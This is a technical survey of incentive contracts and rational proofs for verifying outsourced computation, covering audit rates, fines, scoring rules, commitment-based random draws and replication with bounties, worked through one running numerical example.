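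All the contracts in the table leave the agent indifferent between honesty and guessing. Pham and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent chooses honesty, but a careful client would rather not rely on that. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) assumes instead that agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the party paying for the audits. Under that assumption, no algorithm can compute exactly optimal audit rates, but a fast algorithm can get as close to optimal as desired. The client can add a margin of safety at little extra cost. In the running example, raising the audit rate from 20 to 22 percent makes guessing worse than honesty by 1 per job and raises the total cost from 18 to 18.8.

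### When delegation is worth its cost

If the client audits by re-running the program, *γ* is also what it would pay to do the job itself. Without fines, delegation is cheaper only if 2√(*γK*) < *γ*. Squaring both sides and dividing by *γ* gives

*γ* > 4*K*.

Delegating therefore saves the client money only if the agent can do the job for less than a quarter of the client's own cost. In the running example, the agent's cost is exactly a quarter of the client's, so the client breaks even. If running the program cost the client 90, the client would pay a reward of 30, audit a third of the jobs and spend an average of 60 per job.

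The rule requires enough capacity to audit up to half of all jobs, and it holds only if *H* is at most 2*K*, meaning that the agent does not have very profitable work elsewhere. With a fine of 40, the client spends 10 + *γ*/5 per job, so delegation saves the client money once *γ* exceeds 12.5. The fine therefore makes it worth hiring an agent that is only a little cheaper than the client.

Pham and colleagues prove that a client should delegate either all of its jobs or none of them. Suppose a client has 100 jobs, can re-run only ten and collects no fines. If it delegates them all and audits ten, it pays a reward of 100 for each job and spends 400 on audits, for a total of 10,400. If it does five jobs itself, it can audit only five of the other 95. The audit rate falls to one in nineteen, the reward rises to 190, and the total comes to 18,450. Khouzani, Pham and Cid write in *Incentive Engineering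 for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion* that a client short of computing power should use all of it for random audits.

Audits matter less if wrong answers come to light by themselves. Eidenbenz and Schmid, in *Combinatorial Agency with Audits*, study a project in which agents cannot be fined and receive their payment only if the project succeeds. Let *t*₁ be the probability of success if an agent does its work, *t*₀ the probability if it does not, and *π* the probability of an audit. The smallest payment that makes an agent with honest cost *c* work is

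*c*/(*t*₁ − *t*₀(1 − *π*)).

If the project appears to succeed whatever the agent does, both probabilities are 1 and the payment is *c*/*π*. With a cost of 10 and audits on one job in ten, the payment is 100, in agreement with Pham and colleagues. But if half of wrong answers cause a visible failure, *t*₀ is 0.5, and a payment of 20 is enough without audits. Auditing one job in ten would lower the payment to about 18, saving about 2, but the audits would cost 4.

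### Paying more for an answer that passes an audit

The client who pays 100 for every answer wastes most of the money. Nine out of ten answers go unaudited, and the agent gets 100 for each of those whether it ran the program or guessed, so those payments give it no reason to be honest.

Pham and colleagues therefore consider a contract with two rewards: *r*₀ for an unaudited answer and *r*₁ for one that passes an audit. An honest agent earns (1 − *λ*)*r*₀ + *λr*₁ − *c* on average, where *c* is the honest cost. An agent that guesses earns (1 − *λ*)*r*₀ − *λf*. The payment for unaudited answers appears in both expressions and cancels out, which leaves

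*λ*(*r*₁ + *f*) ≥ *c*.

Only the money that depends on the audit keeps the agent honest, so the client should make *r*₁ as large as its budget allows. The client then sets *r*₀ just high enough for an honest agent to cover its costs.

In the running example, a client who collects no fines, audits one job in ten and pays 100 for each passed audit can pay nothing for unaudited answers. The agent receives an average of 10 per job, which equals its honest cost, and the audits cost the client 4 per job. The client therefore spends 14 per job, compared with 104 when every answer earns 100 and the agent makes a profit of 90.

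In general the total is *c*(1 + *γ*/(*R* + *F*)). The formula printed in Proposition 4 of *Optimal Contracts for Outsourced Computation* is different and gives a total of 5 in this example, which is too low because the agent alone must receive 10 on average. Substituting the paper's own audit rate and rewards into the sum it minimizes gives 14.

The correct formula depends only on *R* + *F*, so a large prize has the same effect on the total as a large fine. A client with a big budget can therefore hire an agent who has nothing to deposit. If the agent can also pay a fine of 40, the client needs to audit only one job in fourteen, and the total falls to about 12.9. The client must then pay about 3.1 for each unaudited answer, because with fewer audits the agent wins the prize less often and the prize alone no longer covers its cost.

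Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied the same problem in lending, where an investor can learn how a firm's project turned out only by paying for an audit. Without an audit, the firm's payment to the investor has to be a fixed amount, because the firm would otherwise report whatever outcome lets it pay least. The best contract with non-random audits therefore looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum if it can, and the investor audits only when the firm says it cannot. Townsend also showed that random audits can leave both sides better off. Likewise, a client cannot make the payment for an unaudited answer depend on whether the agent did the work.

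Later work added rewards for passing an audit. Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) considered a principal who, much like a tax authority, wants to extract money from an agent of unknown wealth. It found that efficient schemes generally audit at random and give the agent a rebate after an audit. Mookherjee and Png (1989), which *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) places in the same line of research, also found it optimal to audit some taxpayers at random and reward those who had told the truth.

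*Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) shows that such a principal should raise the refund for audited agents to the maximum before giving any refund to unaudited ones, because a refund without an audit also attracts agents who hide part of their wealth. Pham and colleagues' contract follows the same order. It raises the prize to its cap first, then uses the payment for unaudited answers to make up any shortfall. A tax authority can audit people who report little wealth more often than people who report a lot, but the client may be unable to target its audits this way, because a wrong answer to a computation can look just like a right one.

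### Who bears the risk

The contract that costs the client 14 per job on average makes the agent's pay risky. On nine jobs out of ten, the agent spends 10 and receives nothing. After 20 honest jobs, it has a 12 percent chance of having spent 200 without earning anything. The client must also be able to pay 100 for a single job. If it can pay no more than 20 for a passed audit, it has to audit half the jobs, and its average cost per job rises to 30.

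An agent's dislike of risk helps the client when every accepted answer earns the same reward. Pham and colleagues prove that their single-reward contract also keeps risk-averse agents honest. With a reward of 10 and a fine of 40, honesty and guessing both break even on average, but only honesty is certain to, so an agent that dislikes risk prefers honesty. The client could audit such an agent somewhat less, but it does not know how much the agent dislikes risk, so Pham and colleagues recommend designing the contract for an agent that is indifferent to risk.

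With a prize for passed audits and no fine, the effect is reversed. An agent that guesses gets nothing and spends nothing, so it breaks even for certain. An honest agent has a one in ten chance of gaining 90 and a nine in ten chance of losing 10. A risk-averse agent will refuse the job or guess, and raising the payment for unaudited answers would only make guessing more profitable, so the client has to raise the prize instead. An agent that owns 100 and cares equally about equal percentage changes in its wealth needs a prize of about 168, which brings the client's total to 20.8. That is still far below 104, but to set the prize the client needs to know something about the agent's attitude to risk.

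A client with many jobs can remove much of this risk. Suppose one agent does 100 jobs and commits to all its answers before the client draws exactly ten of them for audit. If the agent is honest, it receives 1,000 and the client spends 400 on audits, both with certainty. An agent that guesses some answers does not know how many prizes it will lose, so a risk-averse agent again has more reason to be honest.

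People may also respond to rewards and fines in ways that the expected amounts do not predict. Henderson (2024), in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, ran an online experiment in which 815 participants could earn more by misreporting a coin flip. Without audits, 24 percent cheated. A 10 percent chance of an audit with a $1 reward for honesty raised the cheating rate to 34 percent, while the same chance of a $1 fine lowered it to 10 percent. With a 1 percent chance of a $10 reward, the rate was 16 percent, though the difference from the unaudited group could be random. Adding a $1 fine to the $10 reward gave the lowest rate, 7 percent.

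In every version, cheating still paid between 39 and 50 cents more on average than honesty, so the experiment did not test a contract under which honesty pays more. It involved single decisions over small sums, and a company that runs thousands of jobs has more reason to calculate which choice pays more. For a client who hires individuals, the results still favor combining a rare large prize with at least a small fine.

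### Can the agent trust the client to audit?

Once the agent is honest, every audit confirms a right answer and wastes the client's money. In the contract that costs 18, a client who announces an audit rate of 20 percent but never audits saves 8 per job until agents stop believing the announcement and start guessing. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) argues similarly that a regulator that expects truthful reports has no reason to pay for a check afterwards, so its audits work only if it can commit to them in advance.

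The client is more tempted to cheat when it pays only for passed audits, because it can claim that its random draw never selected an audit and get the work for free. Agents would notice if this went on for 100 jobs, since the chance of no audits in that many jobs is about one in 38,000 at the promised rate of 10 percent. A client that audited 5 percent of jobs instead would be harder to detect, because even an honest client would perform five or fewer audits in about 6 percent of batches of 100.

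A court can see whether the client paid a reward, but not the probability with which the client decided to audit. Pham and colleagues solve this by letting the agents make the random draw without knowing its result. Their two-agent protocol uses commitments, which are messages that the sender cannot change later and the receiver cannot read until the sender provides the key.

Each agent picks a random number, encrypts it and sends it to the client. The client forwards both encrypted numbers to both agents, and only then do the agents give the client their keys. The client decrypts the numbers, combines them and uses the result to look up a plan, such as "give the job to agent 1 and audit the answer". The lookup rule selects each plan with the probability that the contract prescribes. When the job is over, the client passes on the keys so that each agent can compute the plan and check whether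 the client followed it. A client who did not follow the plan must pay a penalty equal to the most expensive outcome under the contract, either two rewards or one reward plus an audit.

The combined number is random as long as one agent picks its number at random and the other's does not depend on it. The client carries all the messages, so it could try to replace one agent's number with one derived from the other's. Pham and colleagues prevent this by requiring a non-malleable commitment scheme, in which nobody can turn one commitment into another commitment to a related number. Standard methods for joint random draws would require the agents to talk to each other directly, but Pham and colleagues chose not to allow this because the agents could also agree on the same wrong answer.

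A client with one agent could supply the second number itself. The client would first seal its number in an envelope, and the agent would then send its own number with its answer and trace hash. The client would then open the envelope, and the two numbers would determine whether there is an audit. The contract would have to treat refusing to open the envelope as a violation, since the client would otherwise refuse whenever it didn't like the result.

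These draws show which answers the client should audit, but they do not prove that the client re-ran the program. A client who expects the answer to be right could save the 40, claim that the answer passed the audit and pay the reward. To prevent this, the agent could seal its trace hash and open it only after the client has produced its own. An honest agent could then tell whether the client had done the work, because the client, like the agent, cannot guess the hash.

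Another remedy is to have someone else run the audits. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government that cannot bind itself to an income tax audit policy can do as well as one that can, if it delegates the policy to a manager whose pay depends only on totals that the public can observe. The government would not do as well by binding itself to the same totals directly. A client could similarly pay someone to carry out the announced number of audits, but would then have to check whether this person had really re-run the program.

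## Rational proofs and the cost of computing they leave out

In the running example, an audit costs the client 40 because it repeats the whole job. Rational proofs replace the audit with a payment that depends on the agent's answer and a tiny random sample of the input. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) chose the payment so that the right answer earns the agent the most on average. The client never finds out whether the answer is right and relies entirely on the agent's wish to earn as much as possible.

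### Paying for a count as if it were a forecast

Their opening example is #SAT, the problem of counting the true/false assignments to a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. A client can easily test one assignment, but a formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ of them, so testing them all is infeasible for a formula with 100 variables.

Azar and Micali treat the count as a forecast. If 2 of the 8 settings of a three-variable formula satisfy it, a randomly chosen setting has a 25 percent chance of doing so, so reporting a count of 2 amounts to forecasting that chance. The client tests a random setting and pays the agent according to a scoring rule, a formula that pays most, on average, when the forecast is the true probability.

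Many reasonable-looking payment rules lack this property. Suppose the client pays the probability the agent assigned to the outcome. A truthful agent earns 0.25 if the setting satisfies the formula and 0.75 if it does not, which averages 0.625. An agent that reports a count of 0 earns 0.75 on average, so agents have a reason to understate the count.

Brier's rule, which dates from 1950 and was meant for weather forecasts, removes this temptation. Let *x* be the true share of satisfying settings and *y* the share the agent reports. In Azar and Micali's version, the client pays 2*y*(2 − *y*) if its random setting satisfies the formula and 2(1 − *y*²) if it does not. The average payment is

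*x* · 2*y*(2 − *y*) + (1 − *x*) · 2(1 − *y*²) = 2 − 2*x* + 2*x*² − 2(*y* − *x*)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero if the agent tells the truth and negative otherwise. In the three-variable example, reporting the true count of 2 earns the agent 1.625 on average, while reporting 3 earns about 1.594. Azar and Micali chose Brier's rule because its payments are bounded, here between 0 and 2. Another popular rule pays the logarithm of the forecast probability, so an unlucky agent could owe any amount.

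The agent only has to find and send one number, whereas producing a cryptographic proof can multiply its work many times over. One message can also settle questions for which ordinary proofs seem to need a longer exchange. For example, a reported count of 0 means that nothing satisfies the formula, and under standard assumptions no ordinary one-message proof can establish this for every formula.

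All of this assumes that the agent cares about any loss, however small. With 100 variables, an agent whose count is off by one loses 2/2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁰.

The loss is larger in a smaller version of the problem, where the agent counts the ones in a string of *n* bits. The client reads one random bit and pays by the same rule, with *x* as the true share of ones. A count that is off by one changes *y* by 1/*n* and lowers the average payment by 2/*n*². This amount is the reward gap, the least an agent can expect to lose by reporting a wrong answer. For 100 bits the gap is 0.0002, while an honest agent earns between 1.5 and 2 on average, depending on the share of ones.

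No other payment formula with the same limits can improve on this gap if the client reads only one random bit. For any report, the average payment is linear in the true share *x*, and its slope is the payment for reading a one minus the payment for reading a zero. All slopes therefore lie between −2 and 2. For two neighboring counts, *k* and *k* + 1, the loss from reporting *k* + 1 when the truth is *k*, plus the loss from the opposite mistake, equals the difference between the two slopes, divided by *n*. The slopes can rise by at most 4 as the report goes from 0 to *n*, so some neighboring pair has slopes that differ by at most 4/*n*. The two losses for that pair sum to at most 4/*n*², so the smaller one is at most 2/*n*².

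### Adding the cost of computing

When computing costs money, honesty is more profitable only if a lazy agent loses at least as much reward as it saves in costs. Campanelli and Gennaro (2017), in *Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations*, have the client arrange this by multiplying every payment by a number *M*. If an honest run costs *C*, it is enough to deter an agent that always answers wrongly if

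*M* ≥ *C*/gap.

Suppose the agent must count the ones among 100 bits and reading each bit costs it 1. Then *C* is 100 and *M* is 100/0.0002 = 500,000, so the client would pay an honest agent between 750,000 and 1,000,000. If the honest cost were 10, as in the running example, the client would still pay at least 75,000 for a job it could do itself for 40. Longer inputs raise the payment further, because *C* grows in proportion to *n* while the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*². For 1,000 bits at the same cost per bit, the client would pay at least 750 million.

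Without such a multiplier, an agent has little reason to count the ones. It could instead report the share of ones among ten randomly chosen bits. Its average loss is twice the variance of this estimate, or 2*x*(1 − *x*)/10, which is never more than 0.05. The agent saves nine-tenths of the work and still collects at least 96 percent of the payment for an honest count. The client gets only a rough estimate, which it could have made by reading ten bits itself.

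Even a multiplier of 500,000 may not deter an agent from skipping work that rarely changes the answer. Suppose each bit is a one with probability 1 in 1,000, and the agent skips the last bit and assumes it is a zero. This saves 1, but the agent loses 500,000 × 0.0002 = 100 only one time in 1,000, for an average loss of 0.1. The client needs a multiplier ten times as large to make skipping the bit unprofitable. As in the contracts of Pham and colleagues, what matters is how much an agent saves per wrong answer, which can be much more than the cost of an honest run.

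### Why guessing pays when there are many tasks

Multiplying the payments works only if the agent has a single task. An agent with many tasks can use the time it saves on one to answer others.

Suppose the agent doesn't look at the input and reports a random count between 0 and *n*. Its average payment before multiplication is

2 − (2*n* + 1)/(3*n*),

whatever the true count is. For 100 bits this comes to about 1.33, so two guesses earn more than one honest run, which earns at most 2. If a guess costs 1, the agent can guess 100 times for the cost of one honest run and collect about 133. An agent that always reports 50 does better still. With *y* = 1/2, Brier's rule pays 1.5 whether the client reads a one or a zero, so the agent earns 1.5 per task without any risk.

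A larger multiplier doesn't help, because it increases the payments for guesses and honest answers by the same factor. Campanelli and Gennaro trace the problem to how slowly the reward declines as the answer gets worse, and report that all the scoring-rule protocols they considered have it. The problem may not matter when the agent has nothing else to do, but volunteer projects and cloud services have a long queue of tasks, so an agent can always move on to the next one.

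The client could charge a fee for each task. With a multiplier of 500,000 and a fee of 750,000, an agent that always reports 50 breaks even. But if an honest agent's input contains 10 ones, there is a one-in-ten chance that the client reads a one and pays only 190,000, which leaves the agent owing 560,000. Few honest agents would accept such a fee, and a client that can collect at most 40 cannot use it.

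### Tying the payment to the work

To rule out this kind of guessing, Campanelli and Gennaro require a rational proof to be sequentially composable. Suppose an honest run costs *C* and earns *R* on average, while a lazy agent spends *C*₁, …, *C*ₖ on *k* tasks and earns *R*₁, …, *R*ₖ. If the lazy agent's total cost is at most *C*, its total earnings may exceed *R* by no more than a small error.

To satisfy this requirement, it is enough that on every task

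*R*ᵢ/*R* ≤ *C*ᵢ/*C* + *ε*,

where *ε* is a tiny number. Adding up the *k* inequalities shows that the lazy agent earns at most *R* times the sum of the *C*ᵢ/*C*, plus *kRε*. The costs add up to at most *C*, so the total is at most *R* + *kRε*. In other words, an agent that does half the work must earn no more than about half the pay. Counting by Brier's rule falls far short of this, since an agent that always reports 50 gets at least three-quarters of the pay for almost no work.

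A random check of a circuit does meet the condition, at least under one way of counting costs. A circuit breaks a program into *S* simple operations called gates. The agent writes down the value at every gate and cannot change these values later. The client picks one gate at random and checks that its output follows from its inputs. If the gate reads part of the program's input, the client also checks that part. The client pays *R* if everything it checks is correct and nothing otherwise.

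Suppose that writing down a gate's value costs 1 and everything else is free. An honest agent then spends *S*. An agent that writes down only *s* values can pass only if the client picks one of those gates, which happens with probability *s*/*S*. This agent spends *s*/*S* of the honest cost and earns, on average, at most *s*/*S* of the reward, so the condition holds with *ε* = 0.

This brings the reward back to a reasonable size. As with the random step checks of Monrose and colleagues, any reward above the honest cost keeps the agent honest without a fine. In the running example, the client can pay 12 and check a single gate.

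The proof's weak point is its cost model, because real agents spend most of their effort computing values and little writing them down. In a circuit made only of AND gates, which output 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, an agent could write 0 for every gate. The check could then fail only at gates that read the program's input. The proof needs an extra assumption, similar to the Unique Inner State Assumption of Belenkiy and colleagues, that faking a gate takes at least as much effort as computing it.

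The check also does little to deter bribery. An agent that computes everything correctly and then changes the final output gets caught only if the client picks the last gate to check. With a million gates and a reward of 12, the agent loses 0.000012 on average, so it would gain from accepting almost any bribe.

### Checking one path through the computation

The client can also question the agent to find a gate to check, so it doesn't have to store all the values. Suppose the task is to count the ones among 128 bits. The agent states the total and the subtotals for the left and right halves. The client checks that the subtotals add up to the total, picks one half at random and asks for the subtotals of its two halves. The client repeats this until only two bits are left, which it reads itself.

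If the total is wrong and the two subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must also be wrong. The client follows a wrong number with probability at least 1/2 at each of the seven levels, so it catches a false total with probability at least 1/128. If the honest cost is 128, a reward of 128² = 16,384 is enough to deter an agent that always reports a wrong total. Under Brier's rule, the client would have to pay at least about 1.57 million. The smaller reward is still unreasonably large for counting 128 bits, but the reward gap, as a share of the largest payment, has risen from 1/*n*² to 1/*n*.

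Campanelli and Gennaro extend the method to ordinary programs. The agent reports the program's final state and then its state halfway through the run. The client picks one half at random, asks for the state at its midpoint, and repeats this until a single step remains, which it checks itself. A run of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds. If the final state is wrong, at least one step must be invalid, so the client catches the agent with probability at least 1/1,024. The client's work depends mainly on how much memory the program uses, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the program's running time.

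An agent can exploit the back-and-forth by inventing states until the last round and then computing one real step to show the client. It gets caught only if the client's choices lead to the beginning of the run, so it collects the reward 1,023 times out of 1,024 for one step of work.

Campanelli and Gennaro consider two remedies. The client could demand instant replies, but on most networks sending a message takes longer than computing one step. The more practical remedy is for the agent to commit to every state before the questions begin. The agent can do this with a Merkle tree, which hashes the states, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. The client keeps that hash and needs only a few others to check any one state.

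They then assume that an agent cannot produce more valid steps than it has computed. An agent that has done a tenth of the work therefore passes about a tenth of the time, and the protocol is sequentially composable. It was the first such protocol for a well-defined class of computations. All sequentially composable protocols known in 2017 paid either the full reward or nothing, and Campanelli and Gennaro did not know whether a protocol based on a scoring rule could be sequentially composable.

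*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* applies the same idea to neural networks. The client checks one neuron in every layer, along a path from a random output back to the input. Checking a single random neuron was unreliable because a false trace typically differs from the right one only in the late layers, so a client that picked an early layer would miss the difference.

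The path check caught every substitution in experiments that replaced the intended model with a very different one. Several attempts to forge a convincing trace also failed. If the check is this reliable, a client with a fine cap of 40 can offer a reward of 10, check one answer in five and spend almost nothing on the checks. However, the formal guarantee covers only models that behave substantially differently from the intended one. It does not cover the substitute a lazy agent would prefer, a model that needs slightly less computation and nearly always gives the same answers.

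### Making wrong answers more expensive

Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, wanted protocols that work even if the agent ignores small losses. They measure a protocol's strength by its utility gap, *u*. If payments cannot exceed 1, an agent that gives a wrong answer loses at least 1/*u* on average, so a smaller utility gap is better, unlike a smaller reward gap. Fixing the largest payment at 1 prevents a designer from making a protocol look stronger by multiplying its payments. Counting *n* bits by Brier's rule has a utility gap of *n*², or 10,000 for 100 bits.

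The basic protocol has a constant utility gap, however long the input is. It handles yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with a certificate that the client can check, such as whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. The client pays 1/2 for a "no". For a "yes", the client runs a randomized test on the certificate and pays 1 if the test accepts and 0 if it rejects. The test accepts a false certificate at most a third of the time.

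If the true answer is "yes", an agent that says "no" gets 1/2 instead of 1. If the true answer is "no", an agent that says "yes" gets at most 1/3 on average instead of 1/2. A wrong answer therefore lowers the agent's average payment by at least 1/6. If computing the answer honestly costs the agent 10, the client has to multiply the payments by 60 to make that loss at least 10. It then pays 60 for a proven "yes" and 30 for a "no".

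These payments are far more affordable than those for counting by Brier's rule, but they do not guarantee that the agent will do the work. An agent that always answers "no" without looking at the question collects 30 every time. An honest agent makes a profit of 50 if the answer is "yes" and 20 if it is "no", so honesty is more profitable only if more than a third of the answers are "yes". The utility gap does not rule out guessing because it measures what an agent loses by being wrong, and an agent that guesses correctly loses nothing.

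Chen and colleagues extend the protocol to problems that a client can solve by asking several such questions at once. The client averages the payments over the questions, so the utility gap grows in proportion to their number. The client needs very little memory but has to read long messages. In 2018, all known protocols in which the client's running time grew only with the logarithm of the input's length had utility gaps that grew as a power of that length.

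### Using cryptography to handle larger programs

Another line of work keeps the small samples but assumes that the agent has limited computing power, which lets the client rely on cryptography. Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald introduced these protocols, called rational arguments, in 2014. Their first protocol handled circuits of small depth, and their 2016 protocol covered every polynomial-time program. The later protocol takes only two messages but relies on fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, consider it too inefficient for real use.

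In their own protocol, the agent's work for a program of *T* steps grows roughly as *T* log *T*, which is close to the work of running the program. The client's work and the number of messages grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. The agent uses conventional cryptographic proofs for its private intermediate values. For values that depend on the public input, the client uses a path check like that used for counting ones.

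The saving matters most when the input is large. Campanelli and colleagues give the example of Groth16, a cryptographic proof that takes very little work to check once the client has processed the input. With an input of about a million entries, that processing can take a thousand times as much work as the main part of the check. A client on a slow connection may also be unable to download the input.

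An ordinary proof cannot always spare the client from reading the input. Suppose the agent claims that a string contains an odd number of ones. Changing a single bit makes the claim false, but a client that reads only a few bits will probably miss the change, so if it accepts the true claim, it will usually accept the false one too. A rational proof only has to make the false claim pay slightly less on average, and a small chance of reading the changed bit is enough for that. But the client still needs a large reward, or many repetitions of the check, to make this difference large enough to cover the agent's costs.

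### Clients who choose the sample to save money

A scoring rule rewards the agent correctly only if the client picks its sample at random. Suppose an agent truthfully reports 90 ones among 100 bits. The agent earns 1.82 on average if the client samples a random bit, but only 0.38 if the client deliberately picks a zero. The client still learns the right count, so it can underpay the agent with no extra work beyond finding a zero.

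Inasawa and Yasunaga (2017), in *Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers*, show that the same problem affects the circuit protocol from 2014. In that protocol, the client follows a random path through a circuit and pays according to Brier's rule along the way. In their example, the client must choose between two gates with expected payments of 15/8 and 7/8. A client that wants to save money always chooses the cheaper one. An honest client would choose each half the time and pay 11/8 on average.

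In their solution, both sides make the random choices together, much as the agents in Pham and colleagues' protocol draw the audit plan. The agent starts with a secret random number and hashes it repeatedly, once for each level of the circuit. It sends the client only the last hash, along with its answer. The client replies with a random number for each level, and the agent then reveals its secret and the values along the path. At each level, the sum of the client's number and the corresponding hash determines which gate comes next.

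As in the audit draw, neither side can steer the result. The exchange takes three messages, whatever the circuit's depth. Inasawa and Yasunaga prove that following the protocol is then an equilibrium for both sides, in the sense that deviating gains at most a negligible amount, as long as neither side can break the hash function. Their proof compares only payments, so the client must still pay enough to cover the agent's computing cost.

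### Removing the client from the exchange

The client could also refuse to pay at all. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically, would prevent this. But exchanging several messages with a smart contract is slow, and the agent has to stay online until the end. A single message containing the agent's answer and everything needed to calculate the payment would be more convenient.

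Cryptographers usually achieve this with the Fiat-Shamir transform, in which the agent calculates the client's random choices itself by hashing the messages so far. This is safe in many ordinary proofs because a false statement is so unlikely to pass that repeated attempts do not help. In a rational proof, however, a false answer may earn the full payment by luck, and an agent that calculates the random choices itself can keep trying until it gets a favorable set.

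Campanelli and Datta found that the transform breaks both the counting protocol and a version of the path check. In the simplest form of the transform, the hash covers the program, the answer and the agent's messages, but not the input, because the aim is to avoid reading the whole input.

The agent can attack the path check with an input of 100 ones and a program that outputs 1 only if every bit is a one. It prepares an honest proof and sees which bits the contract will read. The same proof then works for an input where one of the other bits is a zero. The right answer for that input is 0, but the contract reads only ones and pays the full reward for an answer of 1.

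Including a hash of the whole input stops this attack but not others. Suppose the first 50 of 100 bits are ones and the rest are zeros, and the question is whether there are at least 51 ones. An honest agent reports 50 and earns 1.5. A dishonest agent can report any count from 51 to 100, and each count produces a different hash and so a different random position. About half of these positions contain a one. If the count of 51 leads to one of them, the agent earns 2 × 0.51 × 1.49 ≈ 1.52, more than it would have earned honestly, and higher counts pay even more. The chance that all 50 counts fail is 1 in 2⁵⁰. Campanelli and Datta's attack also changes the threshold, but the agent has enough counts to try even if the threshold is fixed.

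They expect similar attacks to work against other rational proofs, though they have not proved that every non-interactive version fails. For counting, the attack no longer works if someone draws the random bit after the agent has submitted its count. But the agent then has to trust that person not to search for a bit that lowers the agent's payment.

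## Hiring two agents and comparing their answers

In the running example, the client pays 40 to re-run a job that an agent can run for 10. Replication takes advantage of this difference. The client gives the same job to two agents, compares their answers and re-runs the program only if the answers differ. If both agents are honest, the answers match and the client does not have to re-run the program.

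Belenkiy and colleagues analyzed the game this creates between the agents. Suppose each agent gets 12 for an answer the client accepts and pays a fine of 40 for a wrong answer that is caught. Two honest agents each make a profit of 2. An agent that guesses while the other is honest loses 40, because the answers differ and the re-run shows that the guess is wrong. But if both agents return the same wrong answer, the client accepts it and each agent makes 12. This can happen without the agents conspiring, for instance if both installed the same patched software.

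Each agent therefore does best by matching its partner, so the game has an honest equilibrium and a lazy one. Unfortunately for the client, the agents earn six times as much in the lazy equilibrium.

Belenkiy and colleagues remove the lazy equilibrium with a bounty, an extra payment *b* to an agent who exposes a wrong answer. Consider an agent whose partner uses a lazy method that is right with probability *q*. If the agent does the same, it earns *r* − *cost(q)*. If it runs the program, it earns *r* − *cost(1)* + *b*(1 − *q*), where *cost(1)* is the honest cost, because it collects the bounty only when its partner is wrong. Honesty pays at least as well if

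*b* ≥ (*cost(1)* − *cost(q)*)/(1 − *q*).

The client may not know these costs, but it knows that the honest cost is at most *r*, since an honest agent would otherwise have refused the job. A bounty of *r*/(1 − *q*) is therefore always enough. With a reward of 12 and guesses that are never right, a bounty of 12 raises the honest agent's profit to 14, compared with 12 if it joined its lazy partner. When both agents are honest, their answers match, so the client never pays the bounty.

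The bounty has to be much larger if lazy answers are often right. At *q* = 0.9 it would be 120, so the client should still ask for a hash of the execution trace. Belenkiy and colleagues' theorem requires only some positive fine besides the bounty, but this is enough only if *q* is close to zero. For the agent that saves 8 by guessing a single bit, the reward and the fine must total at least 16, so a reward of 12 needs a fine of at least 4.

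The client does not need a bounty if enough agents are honest regardless of incentives. If a share *h* of the pool is always honest and the client gives each job to *m* agents, the client catches a cheat with probability at least 1 − (1 − *h*)^(*m* − 1). With a reward of 10 and a fine of 40, this probability must be at least 20 percent to deter cheating. Two agents per job are therefore enough if a fifth of the pool is always honest. If only 5 percent are, the client needs six agents per job and pays 60, more than it would spend running the program itself.

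### Duplicating only some of the jobs

Giving every job to two agents costs the client at least 20 per job. Pham and colleagues showed that the client can pay less by duplicating a random share *α* of its jobs and giving each of the others to one agent chosen at random. The agents don't know which jobs are duplicated. The client may also audit a share *λ* of all its jobs, taken from those that go to a single agent. If the two answers to a duplicated job differ, the client fines both agents.

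An agent receives any given job with probability *α* + (1 − *α*)/2 = (1 + *α*)/2. With an honest cost of *c*, an honest agent therefore expects to earn (1 + *α*)(*r* − *c*)/2 per job that the client hands out. An agent that guesses while the other is honest gets paid only if it has the job to itself and escapes an audit, which happens with probability (1 − *α* − *λ*)/2. It pays the fine with probability *α* + *λ*/2. Honesty is at least as profitable if

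(1 + *α*)(*r* − *c*)/2 ≥ (1 − *α* − *λ*)*r*/2 − (*α* + *λ*/2)*f*,

which simplifies to

*r* ≥ (1 + *α*)*c*/(*λ* + 2*α*) − *f*.

Khouzani and colleagues restate this result. They write the honest agent's profit as *r* − *c*, omitting the chance of being hired, but reach the same final condition as above.

In the running example, a client who pays 10, can collect a fine of 40 and never audits has to duplicate one job in nine. Its average cost is 10 × 10/9, or about 11.1 per job, compared with 18 for the cheapest contract based on audits. One job in nine is enough because each duplicated job lets the client check two agents. For every nine jobs, agents receive ten copies, two of which are of the same job. Each agent therefore has a one in five chance of being compared with another, the same as its chance of being checked when the client audits 20 percent of jobs.

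Without fines, the client has to give every job to two agents and pays 20, half of what an audit-based contract would cost. The reward never has to exceed the honest cost, however low the fine cap is and however few audits the client can manage. But the client must be able to pay two agents for the same job.

Whether the client should also audit depends on what an audit costs. If it costs at least as much as an honest run, as in the running example, replication alone is cheapest. If it costs less, perhaps because the client checks only a few steps of the trace, the choice also depends on the cap on fines. A higher cap favors replication, because the client can threaten two agents with the larger fine while paying for only one extra run.

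Mixing audits and duplication is cheapest when audits are the better method but the client cannot do enough of them. Let *γ* be the cost of an audit, *Λ* the largest share of jobs the client can audit and *F* the fine cap. The client should mix if *F* is below both *c*/*Λ* − *c* and *c*(*c* − *γ*)/(2*γ* − *c*). If an audit costs no more than half as much as an honest run, only the first limit applies. When mixing, the client audits as many jobs as it can and duplicates just enough others to keep the agents honest.

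For example, suppose an audit costs 6 and the fine cap is 5. A client that can audit two-thirds of its jobs spends 14 per job and needs no replication. A client that can audit only a tenth of its jobs should also duplicate 42.5 percent of them, for a total of 14.85 per job. Replication alone would cost 15, only 0.15 more, so combining it with audits hardly seems worthwhile here.

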